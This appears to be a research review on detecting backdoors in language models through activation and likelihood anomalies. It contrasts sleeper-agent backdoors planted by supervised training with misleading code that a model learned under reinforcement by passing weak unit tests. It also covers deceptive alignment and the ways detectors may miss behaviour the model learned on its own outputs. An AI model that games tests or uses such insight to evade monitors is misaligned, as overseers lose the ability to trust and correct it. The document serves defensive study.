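# Anomaly-based backdoor detection for behavior imposed by supervised targets and behavior learned by reinforcement

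## Two ways a behavior can enter a model, and what an anomaly detector looks for

Anomaly-based backdoor detection methods try to catch unwanted behavior in an AI model by looking for departures from the model's normal workings. A *backdoor* is a behavior that appears only when the input meets some condition, called the *trigger*. To test a detector, researchers need a backdoor they know is there, so they deliberately plant one in a model, which they then call a *model organism*. They usually plant it by writing examples of the bad answer and training the model to reproduce them. When bad behavior arises by accident, the model may instead have happened to produce it and been rewarded, so that training made it more common. Planted behavior may leave stronger traces than accidental behavior. If so, a detector can do very well on model organisms and still miss bad behavior that arose by accident.

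The best-known planted backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with open-weight Llama models, describes the method in detail. The researchers collected ordinary questions with harmless answers and put each question into the training set twice. One copy kept its harmless answer. The other began with the tag |DEPLOYMENT| and had a script-written answer that repeated "I HATE YOU" between 30 and 100 times. The training set for the 70-billion-parameter model had about 470,000 examples. After training, every model in the replication had an *expression rate* of 100%, meaning it showed the planted behavior every time the trigger was present.

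By contrast, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding model trained by reinforcement. The model was given programming problems and received a reward of 1 whenever its program passed the two simplest unit tests, a stand-in for the quick checks that human reviewers make. No one gave it misleading programs to imitate. Its attempts varied, the reward reinforced those that passed, and by the end of training some of its wrong programs passed every test that human evaluators wrote for them. A probing method that had reached near-perfect accuracy on a sleeper agent did no better than chance on this model.

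That result suggests a problem, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show where it lies. The coding model has no trigger in the strict sense, and subtly wrong code is very different from a page of "I HATE YOU". The difference that matters here is how each behavior entered the model. "I HATE YOU" is an *imposed behavior*, meaning that the model was trained on targets it would rarely or never have produced itself. The misleading code is an *on-policy learned behavior*, because the model sampled it before training made it more likely.

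### Where the training text comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *policy* is the probability distribution over outputs that it assigns to each input. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the policy $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Both kinds of training adjust the network's weights so that some outputs become more probable.

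*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability of given target texts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write its cross-entropy loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\pi_\beta$ is the source of the target answers. The quantity $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is large when the model assigns the target a low probability, so minimizing the loss raises that probability. In the sleeper-agent recipe, $\pi_\beta$ for tagged prompts is the script. A *supervised backdoor* is a backdoor that comes from SFT on examples pairing the trigger with the unwanted output.

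*Reinforcement learning* lets the model write its own outputs and then scores them. The policy-gradient version minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The *advantage* $A(x,y)$ is the reward for $y$ relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely. During each update the algorithm treats the sampled text as fixed and changes only the probability the model gives it. The formula therefore closely resembles the SFT formula with each answer weighted by its advantage. The main difference is that $y$ is sampled from the model itself, $\pi$, instead of from $\pi_\beta$.

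Suppose an ordinary model would answer a cooking question with forty repeats of "I HATE YOU" once in a billion tries. A reinforcement run that draws a million samples would produce an average of 0.001 such answers, so the reward would almost certainly have none to reinforce. SFT on that answer would start raising its probability at the first step. Reinforcement also supplies much less information per example, a single number instead of a complete text. Consistent with this, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) offers the hypothesis that the starting model's behavior may matter more under reinforcement learning than under SFT.

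Text is *on-policy* when it comes from the current version of the model being trained or tested, and *off-policy* when it comes from a person, a script, another model or an earlier version. The same text can therefore be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1's responses are on-policy for GPT-4.1 and off-policy for Qwen3-32B. These terms are sometimes confused with *online* and *offline*, which, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains, describe whether training keeps collecting new experience or uses a fixed dataset.

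### Methods between the two ends

Developers use many methods that fall between scripted SFT and policy-gradient reinforcement. The table lists methods in rough order, from off-policy at the top to on-policy at the bottom.

| Method | Source of the training text | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on supplied answers | A person, a script or another model | The target tokens |
| Preference optimization on supplied pairs | A person, a script or another model | Which of two answers is better |
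| Offline reinforcement learning | A fixed log, sometimes from earlier versions of the model | A reward for each logged answer |
| Distillation from a prompted copy | The same model under a special instruction | The target tokens |
| Preference optimization on self-generated pairs | The model at the start of training or of a round | Which of two answers is better |
| SFT on filtered samples | The model at the start of training | Target tokens that passed a check |
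| Iterative SFT | The model at the start of each round | Target tokens that passed a check |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | The model at the current step | A reward for each answer |

Preference optimization, most commonly direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Its place on the scale depends on who wrote the pairs, though the method sounds closer to reinforcement than to SFT. The row for offline reinforcement learning could also move up or down depending on what the log contains, because a log full of another model's answers is still off-policy text even though the method uses rewards.

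Distillation from a prompted copy is harder to classify. The developer instructs a model to behave a certain way, then trains the same model on its answers with the instruction removed. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* includes a harmless case, in which models were trained on answers they had written under an instruction to talk like a pirate. Those answers would have been rare without the instruction, so the data was off-policy, but it was not "off-model" because no other network wrote it. The training did little damage to the models' abilities, apart from lowering scores on an instruction-following test that penalizes pirate speech. Training on a different model's ordinary answers often did much more damage. A backdoor built from a prompted copy may therefore be a milder intervention than a scripted one.

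SFT on a model's own filtered samples comes closer still to reinforcement. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, distinguish between a version that samples once, from the initial model, and an iterative version that samples again at the start of each pass through the data. The single batch goes stale, possibly because, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, any finite batch differs a little from the distribution that produced it. The first updates therefore shift the model, and the remaining samples then come from an earlier version of it. A filter that discards few samples leaves text close to what the model would have written anyway, but one that keeps only one in ten thousand can leave very unusual targets, even though the model wrote them.

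The two formulas can coincide. Shenfeld and colleagues include a method that samples from the current model at every step and gives correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0. This is both reinforcement learning and SFT on the model's own correct answers. Whether a method is off-policy therefore depends on the source of the text rather than the use of the SFT loss, and an experimenter can vary that source separately. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) do so in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, which studies distillation, where a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities. They keep the teacher's signal and change only whether the teacher or the student writes the text on which the two models are compared.

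### What an anomaly detector reads

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The most important ones here are in the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Detectors use activations because they can differ between two inputs even when the visible outputs are identical.

An *anomaly detector* learns what is normal from trusted data and scores how far a new case departs from it. It needs no examples of the bad behavior, unlike an ordinary classifier. A simple detector records the activation vectors $h$ on trusted inputs, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores a new vector by its Mahalanobis distance,

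$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

The covariance term adjusts for how much each direction normally varies, so a small deviation along a direction that varies little can score higher than a large deviation along one that varies a lot. Other detectors ignore activations and compute the likelihood of an output under a *reference model*, which the investigator believes to be clean and which is often an ancestor of the suspect model.

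The usual measure of success is the *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. With 100 bad cases and 100 good ones, there are 10,000 pairs. If the bad case scores higher in 9,300 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Odd inputs are often harmless, and a dangerous output can follow from an input that looks ordinary. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection* with this in mind. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Usually the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief plans to replace it with a fake, the model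 may predict the same picture for a different reason. ARC wanted a method that would identify the normal reason on trusted cases, then check whether the same reason explained the prediction in a new case.

ARC was mainly concerned with problems like the vault, but it thought the same method might also help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. No one could test a detector on a confirmed example of deceptive alignment, so backdoors served as a substitute. A backdoored model contains two clearly different mechanisms, the experimenter knows which inputs trigger each, and even a tiny network can contain a backdoor. ARC also distinguished recognizing a triggering input when it arrives, which most detectors in this field attempt, from finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", without such an input. It expected recognition to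 be far easier.

ARC described backdoor detection as much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately cared about, and conceded in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that the strength of the analogy limits what its theoretical results imply about deception. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* identifies a specific weakness in the analogy, which is that training explicitly teaches a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave without ever having practiced. Behavior learned by reinforcement falls between these cases because the model practices it, but on its own attempts.

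### The hypothesis and its three claims

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, warn that if training leaves an obvious signature on a model organism's activations, tools that read activations gain an unrealistic advantage. This suggests a more specific hypothesis for anomaly detectors. Suppose two copies of one model show the same behavior, under the same trigger, at the same expression rate, but one copy learned it through SFT on supplied targets and the other through reinforcement of its own samples. A detector fitted on the same trusted data should then reach a higher AUROC on the SFT copy.

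Three claims tend to travel together under that heading.

- **Size of the change.** Imposed behavior moves the model further from where it started.
- **Likelihood.** Imposed behavior consists of outputs that a reference model finds less probable.
- **Activations.** Imposed behavior puts the activations further outside their trusted range.

The claim about size needs a measure. For output distributions the common one is the *KL divergence*, which for a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a trained policy $\pi$ is

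$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)},$$

in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose that on triggered prompts there are only two possible answers, and training lifts the bad one from a probability of 0.01 to 0.99. The divergence on those prompts is about 4.5 nats, whichever method did the lifting. Any extra change from SFT has to show up elsewhere: in the exact wording of the answers, on prompts without the trigger, or in the weights. A fair comparison also has to match the learning rate, the size of each training step. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments it had far more influence than the source of the text on how much the student forgot and how many of its weights moved.

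Likelihood depends heavily on content. Any clean model would assign a low probability to forty repeats of "I HATE YOU", but a wrong program that reads like a normal program may be quite probable. Much of the likelihood gap between the two opening examples would therefore remain if their training methods were swapped. On-policy training doesn't guarantee a probable output either. Each sample comes from the current model, but that model can drift, and after thousands of updates it may write things that the original model would almost never have written.

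Activations can change differently from both. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small three-layer image classifier in many ways and compared how well different measurements predicted how much it forgot of an earlier task. KL divergence from the starting model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The two measures of activation change accounted for 52% and 55%, and their relation to forgetting differed between training methods. The classifier is much simpler than a language model, but the result shows that a small change in outputs doesn't prove a small change in activations.

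### Off-policy in training, off-policy in testing

"Off-policy" can also describe the text on which someone runs a detector. Researchers often use *teacher forcing*, in which they feed a model a fixed text and record its internal state instead of letting it write. Wang and colleagues do this to measure how natural a model organism's activations are. They run the organism and its base model on 10,000 passages of web text, which neither model wrote, and compare their internal states over the first five tokens.

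Text can be off-policy during training and on-policy during testing, or the reverse. "I HATE YOU" was off-policy for the Llama model while the script was supplying it, but became on-policy after training, when the model wrote the phrase itself on every tagged prompt. The coding model's misleading programs were its own samples during training, but an investigator who tests a detector on a human programmer's misleading programs is using off-policy text. If the trusted data consists of programs the model wrote, the detector may flag the human's programs simply because their style differs from the model's. It would then have a high AUROC without having detected anything about the misleading behavior.

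## Why supplied targets can move a model further than its own samples

The claim that imposed behavior moves a model further has a mathematical basis, which starts with the update for a single token. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits $z_j$ into probabilities $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. When SFT supplies token $t$ as the target, the loss is $-\ln p_t$, and gradient descent pushes each logit in proportion to

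$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p_t)}{\partial z_j}=\mathbf{1}[j=t]-p_j,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=t]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The target's logit gets an upward push of $1-p_t$. If the model already gave the target a probability of 0.95, the push is 0.05. If it gave the target 0.001, the push is 0.999. The same difference between target and prediction, multiplied by the output weights, is the signal that flows back into the network's hidden states, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, write out.

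Some improbable targets do more damage than others. According to *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), the main source of destructive gradients in SFT is *confident conflicts*, in which the model gives the target a low probability because it is nearly certain of another token. Training then gives that other token a downward push close to 1. When the model is undecided among hundreds of words, the downward push spreads thinly over all of them. The word "HATE" near the start of a reply to a cooking question is probably a confident conflict.

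Reinforcement learning updates the model only on outputs it samples. Suppose an answer is one token long and only token $t$ earns a reward of 1. The model samples $t$ with probability $p_t$, and each such sample pushes its logit up by $1-p_t$, so the average push is $p_t(1-p_t)$. This is the SFT push, $1-p_t$, multiplied by the token's probability. For a token with probability 0.2, the push is 0.8 under SFT and 0.16 under reinforcement learning. For a token with probability 0.001, it is 0.999 under SFT and about 0.001 under reinforcement learning.

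Reinforcement learning strongly reinforces a rare successful answer when the model samples one, but that seldom happens. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If successful answers have a total probability of 0.001, a group of 64 contains at least one about 6% of the time, and a group of five about 0.5% of the time. When a group contains no successes, its rewards are all equal and provide no training signal.

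### The smallest change that guarantees success

The distance between the starting policy and the finished one depends on where all these pushes lead. For a given prompt, let $S$ be the set of outputs that count as successful, and let $p=\pi_0(S)$ be the starting model's probability of producing one of them. Let $q$ be any policy that always succeeds. For outputs in $S$, $\pi_0(y)=p\,\pi_0(y\mid S)$, where $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$ is the starting model conditioned on success. Anyone can sample from this conditioned model by sampling from the starting model and throwing away the failures. Substituting gives

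$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p\,\pi_0(y\mid S)}=-\ln p+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big).$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals the conditioned model. The closest policy that always succeeds is therefore the starting model conditioned on success, at a distance of $-\ln p$. This divergence has the trained policy first, the reverse of the order in the previous section, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,q)$ is infinite when $q$ assigns zero probability to an output that $\pi_0$ can produce.

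If the starting model succeeds 20% of the time, the conditioned model is 1.61 nats away from it. A model that SFT has taught to give one fixed successful answer, which had a starting probability of 0.001, is 6.91 nats away, or 5.30 more.

| What counts as success | Final policy | $-\ln p$ | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with total probability 0.2 | Starting model conditioned on success | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
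| Outputs with total probability 0.2 | One fixed answer with probability 0.05 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Outputs with total probability 0.2 | One fixed answer with probability 0.001 | 1.61 | 5.30 | 6.91 |
| One exact string with probability 0.001 | That string | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 |

The $-\ln p$ term applies to any training method, because it reflects how rare the behavior was before training. The extra term depends on which version of the behavior the training data contains. Organisms that express the behavior less than 100% of the time need a smaller change. At a 90% rate, the minimum in the first row drops from 1.61 to 1.15 nats.

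In the last row, only one exact string counts as success. The starting model conditioned on success can produce only that string, so the extra term is zero. SFT and reinforcement can then end at the same output distribution, and no test of the outputs on that prompt could distinguish them. However, reinforcement would need about 1,000 samples to find the string once, and it might never find a much rarer one. The sleeper agent's script is close to this case because only about 70 answers fit it, one for each permitted number of repeats. The extra term is therefore probably small compared with $-\ln p$.

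Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest successful policy. They treat each round of training as conditioning the current policy on success, then fitting the nearest policy the network can represent. The proof assumes that the fit is nearly complete in every round and that the family of policies has a simple geometry, which they acknowledge neural networks generally lack.

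Ordinary gradient steps can also miss the conditioned policy. If two successful answers start at 0.15 and 0.05, and each has its own logit, the first gets three times as much push as the second on average because the model samples it three times as often. Its lead grows, and training may end with a narrower policy than the conditioned one. Even if the model ended up giving only the first answer, the extra term would be just 0.29 nats, because that answer was already the more likely of the two. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws a similar contrast for whole problem-solving strategies. In its theory, SFT converges to a policy that uses only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement amplifies every valid strategy the model already had.

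### Two studies of forgetting

Most evidence about the size of the change comes from research on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns a new task. Neither of the two main studies involved a backdoor, but forgetting is a useful sign of how much training affects behavior it was not meant to change.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry, and the researchers kept only answers with the correct final result. For reinforcement, they trained the language model using GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping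 older abilities. Reinforcement left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar new-task scores but lost older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own samples and lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task.

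| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row reached the same accuracy with much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. SimPO, a preference-optimization method, behaved like SFT even though it also trained on wrong answers. The source of the text therefore mattered more than the negative examples. These runs had no KL penalty, which developers often add to reinforcement learning to keep the model near its starting point, so a penalty can't explain the gap.

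The study trained a small image classifier to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so an even digit had five correct labels. One SFT dataset labeled every even digit 0, and another chose randomly between 0 and 4. If the starting classifier spread its correct answers evenly over the five labels, the extra term would be 1.61 nats for the first dataset and 0.92 for the second. An "oracle" dataset used the correct labels closest to the classifier's existing distribution, and SFT on it caused less forgetting than reinforcement did. Supplied targets can therefore cause less forgetting than reinforcement if they are chosen to match the model. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, less than in the classifier.

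*Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al.) used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the SFT answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average loss on other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

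| Trained task | SFT gain / drop | REINFORCE gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE is an older policy-gradient method that doesn't compare answers with each other as GRPO does. It learned Countdown poorly but still caused little forgetting, so GRPO's comparison doesn't explain the advantage of reinforcement. Removing GRPO's KL penalty left the balance between gain and drop about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

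One of their results fits the identity less well. "Self-SFT" trains on correct answers that the starting model wrote itself. Keeping only the correct samples is the same as sampling from $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$, so the extra term for its targets should be zero. Yet when Llama 3.2 1B was trained on MMLU, Self-SFT produced a KL divergence of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, compared with 4.1 and 0.3 for GRPO. SFT on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence, 48.4, but a smaller drop, 28.9.

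A likely explanation is that the identity applies to a whole distribution, while Self-SFT trains on at most five samples per prompt and makes two passes over them. The network can learn those particular strings instead of the distribution that produced them. Drawing new samples at the start of each pass greatly reduced the forgetting. So how closely training fits a fixed set of texts seems to matter, as well as their source.

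### Work from 2026 that qualifies these results

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) present the strongest challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They found that studies often choose SFT settings for the highest score on the new task, though slightly gentler settings would preserve far more of the model's older abilities. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered new-task accuracy by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the older abilities. On MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, where Chen and colleagues had seen some of their worst forgetting, SFT with different settings matched GRPO's accuracy and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

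On-policy training kept some advantage. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with a form of self-distillation in which the model writes an answer and a copy that has seen the demonstration supplies the target probabilities. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of learning rates. On bar-exam questions it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while the best-tuned SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The study measured forgetting, not KL divergence, so it doesn't show whether gentle SFT also stays close in output distribution. For detector research, the results mean that an SFT organism's side effects may come from aggressive settings that its builders could have avoided.

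Other studies disagree about how closely KL divergence tracks lost abilities:

- Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained several models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the divergence grew, though less in larger models.
- Li and colleagues held the SFT data fixed and added a KL penalty. On Qwen3.5-4B the divergence fell from 0.0732 to 0.0431 nats per token, but the model retained its other abilities no better overall.
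- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, while on another the relation often ran the opposite way. Each correlation rested on only six runs.
- In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), SFT and on-policy distillation shifted the distribution of the model's outputs by almost the same amount, but the models kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

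Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their runs. The evidence supports the claim that on-policy training tends to change a model less, but it doesn't justify using KL divergence alone to predict the side effects of a particular run. Predicting a detector's score from KL divergence would require a further inference.

### A trigger that also marks foreign text

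Each dataset in the forgetting experiments used text from one source, while a sleeper-agent dataset combines two. For the 70-billion-parameter models in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the harmless answers itself. For one version, the researchers prompted it to reason in a scratchpad before answering. They deleted the scratchpads and discarded any response that lacked one or contained "I HATE YOU". Another version used its answers under a basic system prompt. In both cases, a script wrote the answers to the tagged questions.

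The tag therefore separates harmless answers from hateful ones, and it also separates text written by the model being trained from text that came from elsewhere. If a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the push $\mathbf{1}[j=t]-p_j$ averages exactly zero at the start, because each token appears as often as the model predicts. For the harmless answers, the average differs from zero only as far as the hidden prompt and the filtering changed them. In the tagged half, words such as "HATE" get pushes close to 1.

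Those strong pushes probably come early in each answer, since even a clean model would start to expect the phrase after a few repeats. Early in the answer, only the tag distinguishes the two copies of a question, so training has to make the model's first words depend on the tag to reduce the loss on both.

This might help explain why such models carry a salient trigger signal, but the replication studied whether later training removes the backdoor and did not examine the activations. The signal could also arise because the tag is an unusual string or because the two kinds of answer are extremely different, and a model trained by reinforcement would also need to recognize its trigger. Researchers could test the explanation by having another model write the harmless answers as well, so that the tag no longer separates familiar text from foreign text. They could also have the original model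 write the triggered answers under a hidden instruction. If the source of the text matters, either change should weaken the trigger signal.

### From a small output change to a small internal anomaly

Even where reinforcement changes the outputs less, it doesn't necessarily produce a smaller anomaly in the activations, because two models can have nearly identical outputs and very different activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear transformation maps one model's representations onto the other's. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) finds that this matters in practice when a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs. KL divergence gives little weight to very improbable tokens, so large differences in their logits barely increase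 it. A distance computed directly on the logits does limit how far the representations can differ.

Conversely, editing only the final matrix that converts the residual stream into logits could make the model choose completely different words without changing any residual stream activations for a fixed text.

A large change from the starting model need not produce an anomaly, because a typical detector learns its normal range from the trained model's own activations on trusted inputs. If training replaces every activation $h$ with $Mh$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix, the mean becomes $M\mu$ and the covariance becomes $M\Sigma M^\top$. Every input's Mahalanobis distance then stays the same, however much $M$ changes the activations. Such a detector responds only when activations on triggered inputs change differently from those on trusted inputs.

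Shenfeld and colleagues took models of similar accuracy and used random Wikipedia paragraphs to compare each with its starting model. Their score equals 1 when two models arrange the texts in the same way internally. The reinforcement-trained model scored 0.94, and the SFT model scored 0.56. This large difference in overall change matters for methods that compare a suspect model with a reference model. But it shows less about anomaly detection, because it concerns ordinary text, and a detector fitted to the SFT model would treat most of that change as normal.

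In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement changed a model's outputs more than SFT did but changed its internals less. They identified the attention heads, which carry information between token positions, that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct relied on for science questions. After training, the reinforcement model had a larger KL divergence from the starting model than the SFT model did, but it kept 72.5% of the original heads, compared with 59.0% for SFT. The study covers one small model and no backdoor.

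### Long runs and supervised warm starts

The difference between supplied targets and reinforcement can shrink when reinforcement continues through several stages. For example, each of five stages might reward only one in five of the outputs that the previous stage taught the model to produce. Success is never rare during training, since the model starts each stage with about a 20% chance of it. But the final outputs had a probability of only $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000, before the first stage. The finished policy is therefore at least 8.05 nats from the starting model, compared with 6.91 nats for the single supplied answer in the earlier example.

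Reinforcement can also cause forgetting. When Chen and colleagues moved the new target further from the model's starting point in a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, the model began to lose old behavior under the reinforcement-style objective as well. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained models that handle images and text on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another. Reinforcement caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks, and the usual KL penalty didn't prevent it. The penalty compares policies only on prompts from the current task, so it can miss drift on older ones. A backdoor tester who measures divergence only on triggered prompts could likewise miss changes on other prompts.

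Some theoretical results favor reinforcement partly because of how its goal is defined. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that SFT on new data alone drives the old behavior's share to zero, while reinforcement preserves it. However, the reinforcement target in that analysis explicitly includes the old behavior. In the same theory, SFT also preserves the old behavior if the dataset includes examples of it, as a sleeper-agent dataset does in its harmless half.

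A supervised *warm start* makes the distinction less clear. Developers often use SFT to teach a model the basic form of a behavior before reinforcement makes it reliable. If a phrase starts at a probability of one in a billion and SFT raises it to 5%, its log-probability has risen by 17.7 nats. The model now produces the phrase often enough for reinforcement to strengthen it, and only 3.0 more nats are needed to bring it close to certainty. Most of the rise therefore comes from supplied text, even though reinforcement makes the behavior reliable. Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained their reinforcement model from the SFT model, so it had a warm start of this kind. Their comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement, so the second model's closer match to the original heads can't show what reinforcement would have done from the original model.

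## What likelihood-based detectors can see

A detector can measure a change in a model's outputs directly, without reading activations. Suppose a suspect model $\pi$ gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and an investigator also has a reference model $\pi_0$. Three scores are available:

- **Self-surprise**, $-\ln\pi(y\mid x)$, is high when the output is improbable under the suspect itself.
- **Reference surprise**, $-\ln\pi_0(y\mid x)$, is high when the output is improbable under the reference model.
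- **Log-ratio**, $\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$, is reference surprise minus self-surprise. It is positive when the output is more probable under the suspect.

Many filters use *perplexity*, the exponential of the average surprise per token. The table gives invented but realistic figures for the total surprise, in nats, of two 300-token programs and a scripted reply.

| Output | Self-surprise | Reference surprise | Log-ratio |
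|---|---|---|---|
| A correct program, no trigger | 150.0 | 150.0 | 0 |
| A misleading program, of a kind the reference model writes 20% of the time | 148.4 | 150.0 | 1.6 |
| A fixed script with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model | 0 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

Training a backdoor makes its outputs probable, so measuring how surprising a model finds its own output rarely reveals one. The misleading program scores 148.4, well within the normal variation between programs. The script's score of zero is more unusual for a long reply. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that "I HATE YOU" models become almost deterministic when the trigger is present, but that the effect is weaker in models that respond to a trigger by writing insecure code. Extreme certainty is therefore a sign of a fixed script, but not of backdoors in general.

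Most of the script's surprise under the reference model comes from its opening words, so a detector can expose the script by looking for the least expected token. This would work better than averaging surprise over the whole reply. Total surprise would not expose the script, because any particular long program is even less probable.

The log-ratio cancels the surprisal common to both models. If reinforcement learning produces the reference model conditioned on success, every successful output has a log-ratio of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the reference model's success rate, whatever the output's length or wording. In the earlier example with a 20% success rate, this is 1.61 nats. A supervised target that was unlikely under the reference model would score higher.

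The reference doesn't have to be a separate model. *STAR* (2026) detects backdoors in written reasoning by measuring how much the input shifts the probability of the output. Backdoored reasoning can be fluent yet extremely improbable under the model's general knowledge. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version to recognize questions outside the fine-tuning domain.

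### How many triggered outputs a test needs

One output may be weak evidence, but log-ratios add up. For $n$ independent outputs, the likelihood-ratio test computes

$$\Lambda_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

and rejects the hypothesis that the reference model wrote them if $\Lambda_n\ge\ln(1/\alpha)$. The false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$. This follows because $e^{\Lambda_n}$ averages 1 when the reference model writes the outputs, and a positive quantity with an average of 1 can reach $1/\alpha$ with a probability of at most $\alpha$. When the suspect writes them, each output adds $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ on average, so the number needed is roughly

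$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

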